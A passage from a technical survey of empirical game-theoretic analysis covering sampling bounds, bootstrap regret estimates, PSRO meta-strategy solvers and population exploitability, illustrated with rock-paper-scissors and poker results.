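In the 100-entry example, a variance of 0.01 reduces the requirement from 415 samples per entry to 72. At the largest possible variance, 0.25, this formula requires 470, slightly more than Hoeffding's 415. The variance is usually unknown, but analysts can estimate it from the same samples, which slightly increases the number required.

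Another way to reduce the number of simulations is to simulate every profile a few times, drop some, and sample the rest more heavily. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues (2019) drop a profile once the data show that some player would gain too much by deviating from it. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) combined this kind of pruning with variance-based bounds and reached the same guarantees with far fewer samples.

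The regret test is safe only for finding pure equilibria. In each of the nine pure profiles of rock-paper-scissors, some player could gain at least 1 by switching strategies, so the test would drop all nine, although the mixed equilibrium uses every one. For mixed equilibria, the 2019 method drops only strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Cousins and colleagues instead drop a profile once its payoffs are estimated accurately enough, which works for any kind of equilibrium. How much sampling this saves depends heavily on how unevenly the noise is spread across profiles.

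Analysts can also remove some of the luck from each sample. In the supply chain game, much of the noise came from consumer demand, which varied between runs but had a known average. Researchers estimated how much an extra unit of demand raised a strategy's profit (b) and corrected each result:

adjusted profit = profit − b · (demand in this run − average demand).

A technique called control variates cut the simulation needed to estimate payoffs by up to half. Poker researchers use similar corrections to compare programs of nearly equal strength.

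### Checking one solution

The bounds above cover every entry at once, which is more than an analyst needs to judge a single solution. In the two-bidder auction from the survey, for example, payoffs have a range of 28, and with twenty runs per profile Bennett's inequality guarantees only that the errors are below about 5.63. The payoffs themselves are about that size, so the guarantee is useless. Yet the equilibrium of that empirical game, which uses the factor 0.3 with probability 0.35, has a regret of 0.01 in the restricted game.

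Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, estimate the regret of a chosen profile by resampling. If an entry is the average of twenty simulated profits, a computer draws twenty profits at random from those twenty, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this for every entry, then calculates the profile's regret in the slightly different game that results. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these regrets serves as an upper limit on the true regret. In the two-bidder auction, 50 resampled games gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95th percentile of 0.72, far closer to the truth than 5.63.

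The tests of the method covered random games, congestion games and a simulated credit network, with 10 or 100 samples per payoff. A well-calibrated limit should hold 95% of the time, and the method's limits held in 92.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the game and the noise. The tested profiles were equilibria of the same noisy data, so the tests allowed for the risk that a profile looked good by luck.

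The analyst can also use the method to decide when to stop sampling. They pick an acceptable regret and keep simulating the profile and its deviations until the confidence interval lies entirely above or below that value. The survey reports that rules of this kind did better than common rules of thumb.

Bootstrapping comes with no guarantee, however. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that it can be too optimistic when the payoffs are skewed or have outliers. If a strategy suffers a huge loss once in 200 plays and none of the twenty runs included such a loss, no resample will either.

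### Leaving profiles out

Some profiles need no simulation. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) describes a search that keeps a lower bound on the regret of each simulated profile, equal to the largest gain from any deviation simulated so far. The search then takes the profile with the lowest bound and simulates one of its deviations not yet simulated. According to the survey, this usually finds and confirms a profile with low regret after simulating a small fraction of the table.

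Finding an approximate equilibrium can take few simulations. Suppose each of two players has 100 strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Simulating an arbitrary strategy of player 1 against all of player 2's strategies finds player 2's best reply, and simulating that reply against all of player 1's strategies finds player 1's best reply to it. If player 1 then plays each of its two strategies half of the time and player 2 plays its reply, neither can gain more than 0.5 by deviating, because each is playing a best response at least half of the time. This takes 199 of the 10,000 profiles, assuming each payoff is exact once simulated. However, 0.5 is half of the payoff range, and finding an exact equilibrium can require simulating the whole table.

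When a game has many interchangeable players, analysts can solve a smaller game instead. A 21-bidder auction with three strategies has 253 distinct profiles. In a three-player version, each player represents one bidder and treats the other two as groups of ten, so analysts need only 18 of these profiles. The approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but a study of financial markets with up to 216 traders found that it added little regret.

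### Doing without the payoff table

Standard PSRO fills in the whole payoff table without using the results of the thousands of simulated games in which it trains each new strategy. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes the payoffs from those training games instead. In its method, EPSRO, player 1 trains a new strategy while player 2's mixture over its existing strategies shifts towards whichever do best against it. The two approach an equilibrium of a game in which player 1 can use any strategy and player 2 only those in its set. The players then switch roles and repeat the procedure. Each training run produces both a new strategy and an opponent mixture, so EPSRO does not have to fill in a table.

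In the EPSRO poker experiments, each method learned 100 strategies with 10,000 training games for each. The methods with a payoff table also played 1,000 games per entry, which accounted for about 10 million of their 11 million games. EPSRO reached a similar exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker with less than a tenth of the games. It also ran more than 50 times faster, partly because it trains several strategies in parallel.

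EPSRO gives up the fixed opponent that makes an ordinary oracle call a stationary learning problem. The quality of its mixture depends entirely on the training, because there is no separate payoff table from which to recalculate it. EPSRO is also limited to two players.

*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the payoff table and the stored strategies. A single neural network, the generator, turns a short list of numbers, called an anchor, into a complete strategy. GEMS plays each anchor's strategy against opponents drawn from the current mixture and averages the results, so 100 anchors require 100 averages instead of 10,000 table entries. It then raises the probability of the anchors that did well, picks a promising new anchor from a pool of candidates, and trains the generator further.

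In Kuhn poker, GEMS reached an exploitability of about 0.18 after 40 rounds, compared with 0.44 for EPSRO, the next best method. This is still not a good solution for a game small enough to solve exactly. In a pursuit game, GEMS was about six times faster than PSRO.

An analyst can solve a payoff table again, or use it to work out the payoff of any mixture, without more simulation. GEMS has to sample again every round because its averages apply only to the current mixture. Training the generator can also change the strategies that old anchors produce, though a penalty discourages this. The error bound has separate terms for sampling noise, the mixture updates, the choice of anchor and the generator's failure to produce a best response. More simulation alone removes only the first. Sharma and colleagues define exploitability as the best gain available from the current anchors, so it can reach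 zero even when a strategy outside the set would still win.

### What more simulation cannot fix

Running more simulations brings the empirical game closer to the restricted game, but not to the full game, because the missing strategies are still missing. For example, an analyst who leaves scissors out of rock-paper-scissors will still find that paper is the best strategy, however many simulations they run.

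An exact best-response oracle makes it possible to distinguish sampling error from missing strategies. Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value. If each player's best response to the solution is already in the strategy set, the solution's regret in the full game equals its regret in the restricted game, which is at most 2ε. If a response from outside the set gains more than 2ε, sampling error cannot explain the gain, so the set must be missing a useful strategy. A learned oracle gives weaker evidence because it may fail to find such a response.

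Adding strategies and estimating payoffs more accurately both require more simulations. With 194,000 simulations, an analyst can estimate a 20-by-20 payoff table to within 0.1 or a 10-by-10 table to within about 0.046. The smaller table is better only if the ten strategies left out for each player would have made little difference.

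## Choosing the opponents to respond to

Each new strategy is a response to some mixture of the existing ones, so the choice of mixture determines which strategies the analyst finds. A poor choice can misdirect the search even when the payoff table is accurate. Double oracle always uses an equilibrium of the game restricted to the existing strategies, while policy-space response oracles (PSRO) let the analyst choose the mixture.

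### The PSRO procedure

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out PSRO in roughly this form:

```
start with a strategy set X_i for each player i
simulate every profile of these strategies to fill a payoff table
let each player's mixture σ_i be uniform over X_i
for each round:
    for each player i:
        for many training games:
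            draw the opponents' strategies from their mixtures
            play the game and improve a new strategy for player i
        add the new strategy to X_i
    simulate the profiles missing from the payoff table
    σ = meta-strategy solver(payoff table)
```

The meta-strategy solver in the last line is any rule that takes the current payoff table and returns a mixture over each player's strategy set. "Solver" is a generous word, because some of these rules ignore the payoffs. Changing this one line turns PSRO into several older algorithms:

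| Mixture the new strategy trains against | Resulting algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the empirical game | Double oracle (with two players) |
| Equal probability on every finished strategy | Fictitious play |
| The latest finished strategy only | Iterated best response |
| The strategy still in training only | Independent learning |

People use "self-play" loosely for both of the last two. They differ because an independent learner's opponent keeps improving during training.

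### Three rules on rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with Rock in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and have exact oracles. Nash, uniform and latest-strategy solvers then produce these rounds:

| Round | Nash: opponent | Adds | Uniform: opponent | Adds | Latest: opponent | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Rock | Paper | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | ½ Rock, ½ Paper | Paper | Paper | Scissors |
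| 3 | ⅓ each | nothing new | ⅓ Rock, ⅔ Paper | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | finished | | ¼ Rock, ¾ Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

The Nash solver finishes in the third round. With the uniform solver, the oracle returns Paper three times before it returns Scissors (Paper and Scissors tie in round 3, and the table breaks the tie in favor of Paper). The repeats are necessary because each copy of Paper raises Paper's share of the mixture. If the analyst discarded duplicates, the mixture would stay at half Rock and half Paper, the best response would always be Paper, and Scissors would never be added.

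The latest-strategy solver cycles forever, but its strategy set contains all three moves after two rounds, so solving the empirical game at that point gives the exact equilibrium. The rule that chooses training opponents can therefore differ from the rule that produces the final answer.

### The case against responding to the equilibrium

Nash does best in this example, but the game is tiny and the oracle is exact. Lanctot and colleagues raised two objections to using it more generally. In games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players, there may be several equilibria, and the responses fit whichever one the solver happens to pick. In two-player zero-sum games, the responses are not trained against strategies that are not part of any equilibrium.

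The equilibrium of an early empirical game can also change as strategies are added. In round 2 above, it puts all its probability on Paper because Scissors is not in the set yet. This does little harm in a one-move game, but in a game with many moves, a learner may train against a single opponent for a whole round. A poker program that trains only against an opponent who never raises gets no practice at answering raises. If a raising strategy later returns to the mixture, the program may do badly against it, and the next round has to correct this weakness.

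Hennes and colleagues suspected this problem in their code-writing system. The equilibrium often put most of its weight on the newest program, so a model given only the equilibrium's opponents might write a program that beat the newest one but lost to many others. They thought this was a plausible explanation for weaker results but did not test it directly.

Direct evidence that responding to the current equilibrium can be slow predates PSRO. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, credit it to a 2009 workshop paper by Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman. In some of the games Schvartzman and Wellman studied, these responses approached the true equilibrium so slowly that adding random strategies sped up the process substantially. Adding noise to the equilibrium before responding also helped, though nobody could explain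 why. Random strategies also help in the bigger-number game, by skipping most of the intermediate numbers.

The next year, Jordan and colleagues instead looked for a rational closure, a set of strategies in the empirical game that players would have no reason to leave. They added the outside strategy with the largest gain against that set. A closure can contain more strategies than one equilibrium uses, so the search depends less on which equilibrium a solver returns.

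The uniform solver has the opposite weakness. It ignores how good each strategy is, so it keeps producing the same response, as it did with Paper. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues looked for a mixture that favours strong strategies but gives every strategy some probability.

### Joint-policy correlation

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) began by measuring how badly learners can overfit to their training partners. Its main test was a laser tag game on a grid, in which two players each see only part of the map. A player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, and the victim reappears elsewhere. Each game lasts 1,000 steps.

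They trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. Then they paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded the total score of both players, averaged over 100 games. If D is the average score of partners who trained together and O is the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

(D − O) / D.

They call this effect joint-policy correlation. They then repeated the test with their fixed hierarchy of learners, the parallel form of PSRO, using ten learners per player:

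| Map | Independent: same run | Different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |

The losses here are calculated from the average scores. For small3 the paper gives 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match its own averages, but the conclusion is the same. On the largest map, independent learners lost almost three-quarters of their score when matched with learners from other runs, although only the seed differed between runs. In two other games, where players collected apples or walked to a destination, there was almost no loss, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate.

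A shorter hierarchy also helped. The loss on small4 was 15.6% with five learners per player and 24.6% with three. Playing only the top learner's strategy instead of the whole mixture gave losses of 14.7%, 27% and 11.8% on the three maps, so the mixture helped on two maps but not on the largest.

This is strong evidence for training against several opponents instead of one partner that is learning at the same time. It does not show that responding to a Nash equilibrium causes the same problem, because the experiment did not compare Nash with another solver.

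In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and the hierarchy with neural fictitious self-play, which implements fictitious play with neural networks. PSRO and the hierarchy improved faster at first but later levelled off, and fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. Against fixed opponents, however, the PSRO strategies won more. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the lower exploitability of fictitious self-play to how the methods mix strategies: fictitious self-play learns an average strategy that is accurate deep in the game tree, while PSRO draws one whole strategy at the start of each game.

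### Softer mixtures

Several solvers start from the equilibrium and soften it. Many use replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. The probability of each strategy s changes at the rate

dσᵢ(s)/dt = σᵢ(s) · [uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)],

and a computer simulates this in small steps. The process often moves towards an equilibrium but has no general guarantee of reaching one.

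Projected replicator dynamics, the solver that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, sets a minimum probability of γ/n for each of the n strategies in the set. If a step takes any strategy below this minimum, the solver moves to the nearest mixture that satisfies it. In their Leduc experiments with the hierarchy, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, but γ = 0.1 was best for beating fixed opponents.

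A simpler option is to average the equilibrium with the uniform mixture:

σ = (1 − η) · Nash + η · uniform.

Yufei Wang and colleagues used a combination of this kind in 2019 for games about protecting wildlife from poachers. According to Wang and Wellman, it amounts to choosing at random in each round between a double oracle step and a fictitious play step. Responding to the averaged mixture is slightly different, because the best response to it can be a strategy that is not a best response to either the Nash or the uniform mixture.

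Wang and Wellman's solver, regularized replicator dynamics, uses regret to control the softening. It starts from the uniform mixture and runs replicator dynamics until the sum of the players' regrets in the empirical game falls to a chosen threshold λ. Because the sum may never fall that low, the solver also has a step limit, after which it returns the best mixture it has found.

Take the second round of rock-paper-scissors, when the set contains Rock and Paper. If both players choose Rock with probability r, switching to Paper gains r, so the two regrets add up to 2r. The replicator equation becomes dr/dt = −r(1 − r), so Rock's share falls steadily from ½. With λ = 0.5, the solver stops at r = ¼. Here are the mixtures that the different solvers produce from the same two strategies:

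| Solver | Rock | Paper | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| Projected replicator dynamics, γ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Scissors |
| Half Nash, half uniform | 0.25 | 0.75 | Scissors |
| Regularized replicator dynamics, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Scissors |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | Paper |

Against a mixture that plays Rock with probability r and Paper otherwise, Scissors earns 1 − 2r and Paper earns r, so Scissors is the better response only if r is below ⅓. Moderate softening still leads to Scissors and gives the learner some practice against Rock, but too much leads back to Paper.

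Rectified Nash, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims for variety instead. For each strategy in the support of the equilibrium, it trains a new response against only the opponents that strategy already beats or ties. Each response builds on an existing strength and ignores the weaknesses, which should make the set more diverse.

Ignoring weaknesses can also make the search miss the equilibrium strategy. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that earned 0.4 against each of the other three, the equilibrium would be to always play that move. It is the best response to the ordinary mixture of ⅓ each, so training against that mixture finds it at once. Under the rectified rule, Rock trains against Rock and Scissors with probability ½ each. Rock earns 0.5 against that pair and the fourth move earns only 0.4, so the response is Rock again. The same happens for Paper and Scissors,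 so the search never finds the fourth move.

### Why softening can help, and when it does not

Wang and Wellman compared their solver with double oracle, fictitious play and projected replicator dynamics. In two-player Leduc poker, it reached low regret in the full game much sooner than the others, including projected replicator dynamics, previously the best solver for that game. It also beat double oracle and fictitious play in small matrix versions of Hex, Connect Four, Go and a form of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. They repeated the comparison in a computer-security game with 100 machines to attack or defend, using a fixed pool of 125 strategies and five random starting points. Their solver was faster and less variable than double oracle and fictitious play.

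In Leduc poker, every tested value of the threshold λ did better than double oracle by the last round. As λ rose, the results improved and then got worse, as the rock-paper-scissors example suggests they should.

Their explanation depends on the difference between regret in the empirical game and regret in the full game. By construction, the softened mixture has more regret than the equilibrium in the empirical game, but throughout the Leduc runs it had much less in the full game. Likewise, in the rock-paper-scissors example with Rock and Paper in the set, each player could gain 1 in the full game by deviating from the equilibrium, but only 0.5 by deviating from ¼ Rock and ¾ Paper. The new strategy therefore trains against opponents that are harder to exploit.

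This suggests responding to whichever mixture of the current strategies has the lowest regret in the full game. Wang and Wellman tried this, and it did worse than a moderate amount of softening. They point out that the mixture may hardly change between rounds, which makes the responses to it too similar. In the example, the lowest-regret mixture is ⅓ Rock and ⅔ Paper, against which Paper and Scissors do equally well. If the oracle returns Paper, which is already in the set, the mixture stays the same and the search can remain stuck there forever.

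A later comparison gives a different ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested several solvers on Goofspiel, a game in which two players secretly bid cards for a series of prizes, with 13 cards each. All the methods had the same total number of simulated steps and learned their responses by reinforcement learning. The scores are estimates of population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the strategies found could reach in the full game, and this paper averages the two players' regrets instead of adding them:

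| Solver | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

Projected replicator dynamics was the worst of the three at every stage, although it had beaten double oracle in earlier work on Leduc poker. The minimum weight it gives weak early strategies cannot fully explain this, since the uniform solver gives them even more weight and did better. The test did not include the regularized solver, and each method had only four runs. Still, the results rule out a single ranking of solvers that holds for every game.

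Regret curves for a solver's own mixture reflect the quality of both its strategy set and its final mixture, whereas population exploitability depends only on the set.

### Solvers found by automated search

If no solver is best everywhere, a computer can search for better ones. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve for this, the language-model search that also wrote strategies for rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker. AlphaEvolve separately rewrote two parts of PSRO: the training solver, which chooses the opponents for the next response, and the evaluation solver, which chooses the mixture whose exploitability counts as the result. Both solvers started as the uniform rule.

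The search scored each candidate by its exploitability on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice (a bluffing game) with five-sided dice. The oracles and payoffs were exact, so the scores reflected the solvers rather than randomness in training. The winner was then tested on fourteen other games.

The winning program, SHOR-PSRO, is a modified form of regret matching. Ordinary regret matching keeps a running total for each strategy of how much more it would have earned than the current mixture, then chooses strategies in proportion to their positive totals. SHOR-PSRO's training solver repeats these steps for each player:

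1. Calculate each strategy's payoff against the opponents' current mixtures, and subtract the average payoff across the set.
2. Extrapolate the trend, using 1.5 times the latest figure minus 0.5 times the one before.
3. Add a small bonus for strategies with low probability, rescale the results, and add them to running totals that cannot fall below zero.
4. Set the probabilities in proportion to the totals, then blend in a second mixture that concentrates on the highest-paying strategies.

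The weight of the blended part falls from about 30% at the start to 5% after 75 rounds of PSRO, and the bonus shrinks over the same period. The solver takes 1,000 to 5,000 steps, depending on the size of the set, and returns the average of its mixtures.

The evaluation solver follows the same procedure with different settings. It has no bonus and almost no blending, takes 8,000 to 15,000 steps, and returns the last mixture instead of the average. It seems sensible to explore during training and compute a sharper solution at the end.

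Li and colleagues tested whether the program needed all this by changing one part at a time. The table gives the typical exploitability after each change, as a multiple of the original program's, so figures below 1 are improvements. It also includes a much simpler solver that they distilled from the results:

| Version | Four training games | Fourteen test games |
|---|---|---|
| Training solver used for both jobs | 0.60 | 0.95 |
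| Evaluation solver used for both jobs | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| No regret matching, only the high-paying strategies | 196 | 18.5 |
| No blending with the high-paying strategies | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| Simplified solver (PM-PSRO) | 1.09 | 0.87 |

The search found two solvers that worked together, but the training solver alone was enough. Using it for both training and evaluation gave better results, even on the games that the search had optimised for. Using the evaluation solver to choose training opponents gave much worse results.

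PM-PSRO therefore uses a single solver. At each step it subtracts the average payoff across the set from each strategy's payoff, adds the difference to that strategy's running total, and plays the strategies with positive totals. It starts with 1,000 steps, takes 20 more for each strategy added to the set, and returns the average mixture. With only Rock and Paper available, it goes straight to Paper, as Nash does, so its advantage must come from larger games.

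SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO each finished in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12, compared with uniform, Nash, projected replicator dynamics and other established solvers. They also beat the established solvers on randomly generated games with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each, with 1,000 games for each size. That test left out Nash because its linear program works only for two players.

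The random games are the best evidence that the solvers are not just tuned to card games. All the results come from one run of the search, the simplification took human judgment, and neither solver has a proof of convergence. The largest test game had about 350,000 situations that a player can tell apart, and no test used learned responses. If each established solver was scored on its own mixture, as is standard in PSRO, some of the advantage may come from better final mixtures rather than better strategy sets.

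### What no solver can guarantee

All the solvers above calculate their mixtures from the payoffs between strategies already in the set, or from the list of strategies alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such rule, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding all N strategies. The theorem assumes exact best responses, and "finding an equilibrium" means that some mixture over the set has zero exploitability in the full game.

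The proof builds the game while the rule is running. Each time the rule produces a mixture, the proof tries to invent a strategy with three properties:

- It is a best response to the current mixture.
- It was not a best response to any earlier mixture, so the earlier rounds would have gone the same way if it had existed all along.
- It beats every strategy invented so far.

The rule cannot account for this strategy because no entry in the payoff table depends on it. If an existing strategy exploits the current mixture heavily enough, the proof uses it as the response, and the round adds nothing new. If this goes on forever, the rule never finds an equilibrium. Otherwise the process continues until there are N strategies. The Nth strategy beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium, and PSRO finds it last.

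The bigger-number game has the same limit for a simpler reason. Starting from 0, each best response is one number higher than the last, whatever the mixture, so switching solvers would not help.

Zhang and colleagues' second theorem shows that for any rule for choosing the opponent, there is a game that forces the rule into its worst case, but in which a different rule finds the equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies in the equilibrium's support. If S is 1, the different rule takes three rounds, however many strategies the game has. In that case the equilibrium strategy is a best response to a particular mixture of the first three strategies. The original rule is slow because it keeps choosing the wrong mixture, even though the strategies it needs are available almost from the start.

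The faster solver is not a practical algorithm, because choosing that mixture requires payoffs from the full game. But it shows that progress can be slow either because no short sequence of best responses leads to a solution or because the solver fails to find one that does. An analyst cannot determine which from the payoff table alone.

These are worst cases for finding an exact equilibrium, and PSRO can reach a near-equilibrium much sooner. In a version of the bigger-number game where each number k beats every lower number by 1/2ᵏ, PSRO must still add the numbers one at a time. But once the set contains 0 to 9, neither player can gain more than 1/1,024 by deviating from 9. If the game has 100 numbers, the exact equilibrium is still 90 additions away, but few analysts would care about so small a gain. In the original game with Nash responses, a player can still gain a lot by deviating until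 the last number is added.

The theorems also do not estimate how often such games occur in practice. They do not cover learned oracles either, since a response that is not the best one may skip several steps. They do show that no formula for choosing the mixture from the current payoff table alone is guaranteed to be quick in every game. Improving on such formulas requires information from outside the table. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, for example, obtains it by training responses to several mixtures and testing which one improves the strategy set most.

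## Judging a strategy set by its best mixture

An analyst needs a measure of how good a strategy set is to find the strategy that would improve it most. The usual measure is the regret, in the full game, of the restricted game's equilibrium. This regret can increase as the set grows, as it did in the four-strategy game that Jordan and colleagues devised.

Double oracle avoids the problem in that game by adding strategy 4 straight after strategy 1. It does not always do so well, however. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a game with three strategies in which double oracle's own solution gets worse. The game is symmetric, and these are the row player's payoffs:

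| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both players start with A, each could earn 1 by switching to B, so the exploitability is 2. Both add B, and the equilibrium of the new restricted game is for both to play B. Each could now earn 2 by switching to C, so the exploitability rises to 4. In the third round, both add C and reach an equilibrium of the full game. McAleer and colleagues also built a larger version with nine strategies, in which double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

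McMahan's precaution of saving the best bounds found so far would limit the damage. After the second round it would return A, with an exploitability of 2. But the players could do better with the strategies they already have. If both play A with probability ⅔ and B with probability ⅓, then B and C each earn ⅔ against that mixture and A loses, so the exploitability is only 4/3. The second round therefore improved the strategy set, even though the equilibrium of the restricted game did not reflect the improvement.

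### The minimum-regret constrained profile

Jordan and colleagues proposed judging a set by the best profile that the players could form from it. They called this the minimum-regret constrained profile: of all the profiles that use only strategies in the set, it is the one with the lowest regret in the full game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of this profile is the population exploitability of the set:

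PE(X) = min over mixtures σ on X of exploitability(σ).

The restriction applies only to σ. The deviations that determine its exploitability can be any strategies in the full game.

Population exploitability never rises as the set grows. If X is part of a larger set X′, every mixture on X is also a mixture on X′ that gives the new strategies zero probability. The minimum exploitability over mixtures on X′ therefore cannot be higher than the minimum over mixtures on X.

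The same argument applies to regret in other games. In the game of Jordan and colleagues, the two measures compare like this:

| Strategies in the set | Each player's regret at the equilibrium | Lowest regret possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, playing only strategy 1 gives the lowest regret. Strategies 2 and 3 are useless here, and adding them doesn't change the right-hand column, although the middle column makes them look harmful.

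Population exploitability is zero exactly when the full game has an equilibrium that uses only strategies in the set. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on evaluating strategy exploration, recommend the measure because it has both of these properties. A related measure, "population effectivity", appears in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021). It is the payoff that one player can guarantee with the strategies in its set. Higher is better, and it never falls as the set grows.

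As with exploitability, definitions differ. For the set {A, B} above, the sum of the players' regrets is 4/3, but Zhang and colleagues would report the average, 2/3.

Computing the measure is harder than solving the restricted game. In a two-player zero-sum game it splits into two separate problems, one for each player:

PE(X) = min over σ₂ on X₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂) − max over σ₁ on X₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂).

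Each half is a linear program if all the opponent's strategies in the full game can be listed. In other games, finding the best profile is generally a non-convex problem with many local minima, and evaluating each candidate profile requires computing new best responses in the full game.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of profile matters in random zero-sum games with 200 strategies per player and payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000. They drew 30 strategy sets of different sizes. For the five sets with three strategies, the equilibrium of the restricted game had an average regret of 527, while the lowest-regret profile averaged 317. For the five sets with thirteen strategies, the averages were 386 and 180, though in one of these sets the two profiles had equal regret. They also tried an approximation that takes less computation because it needs only the best responses to pure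 strategies. Its profiles averaged 386 for the smallest sets and 286 for the largest, and were usually better than the equilibrium but sometimes much worse.

### One evaluation solver for every method

Researchers who compare two meta-strategy solvers usually have to settle for an easier measure, the regret of a mixture that a solver picks. Wang and colleagues show that scoring each method on the mixture from its own solver can give the wrong answer about which method explores better. They found this practice in the paper that introduced PSRO, in the code of OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, and in earlier work from their own group.

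Their example is a symmetric zero-sum game with these payoffs:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both double oracle and PSRO with the uniform solver start from P and add R. Double oracle then responds to R and adds Q, which completes the equilibrium. The uniform solver responds to an equal mixture of P and R, and its best response is R again, so it only adds Q a round later. The sums of the two players' regrets are:

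| Round | Double oracle: set | Nash mixture | Uniform solver: set | Uniform mixture | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 6 | P | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | P, R | 4 | P, R | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | P, Q, R | 0 | P, R | 2.73 | 4 |
| 4 | finished | 0 | P, Q, R | 2.05 | 0 |

If each method is scored on its own mixture, the uniform solver is ahead in round 2, with 3 against 4. But both methods have the same strategies in that round, so neither has explored better. In round 3 the uniform solver's score improves although it has found nothing new. In round 4 its score is still 2.05, even though its set already contains an exact equilibrium. Scoring both methods on the Nash mixture gives them the same score whenever their sets are the same.

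Wang and colleagues therefore propose a consistency rule that all the methods in a comparison be evaluated with the same solver, chosen independently of the solvers that direct their training. The rule applies to comparisons of strategy sets. Someone measuring how well fictitious play performs as a complete algorithm should still score its own average mixture.

The rule changed how the solvers compared in several games. In results averaged over ten starting points for a random game with 100 strategies per player, the uniform solver appeared to lead for the first thirty rounds and then fall behind. When the solvers were scored on the lowest-regret profile instead, double oracle led in those early rounds as well. Double oracle also beat the uniform solver in Kuhn and Leduc poker when the Nash mixture was used for both solvers.

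Projected replicator dynamics seemed much better than double oracle in Leduc poker. When Wang and colleagues scored both methods on Nash mixtures, they differed little. When both were scored with projected replicator dynamics, they improved at similar rates at first, and projected replicator dynamics ended with a small, steady lead. The original ranking was correct, but most of the gap came from scoring the two strategy sets differently.

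A consistent solver can still be a poor way to evaluate strategy sets. When Wang and colleagues evaluated double oracle in Leduc poker by the regret of the uniform mixture, regret rose over much of the run, as though new strategies were making the set worse. They suspect that double oracle finds strategies that exploit the current equilibrium but play badly in general. Such strategies are useful in the restricted game because they rule out bad solutions, but the uniform mixture plays them as often as any others.

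When the lowest-regret profile takes too much computation to find, they suggest trying several solvers on all the runs and evaluating every method with the solver that has the lowest total regret. The solver may also change from round to round, as long as it is the same for every method in a given round.

Judging a strategy set by its best mixture still requires the regret in the full game. For large games, researchers often pool the strategies from all their runs into one "combined game" and look for deviations only there. This gives a lower bound on the full-game regret, which may be much looser for some methods than for others. In a poker test where exact regrets were available, profiles from the uniform solver had higher regret than those from the other methods in the full game but lower regret in the combined game. This can happen when one method finds strategies that exploit another's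 profiles but not the reverse.

### Responding to the best mixture

McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle computes the lowest-regret profile in each round by solving two games instead of one. In the first, player 1 may use only X₁ and player 2 may use any strategy; in the second, the roles are reversed. The restricted players' mixtures together form the lowest-regret profile, and the algorithm adds each player's best response to it. The profile's exploitability therefore equals the population exploitability and never rises, so a user can stop at any round without getting a worse answer than in an earlier one.

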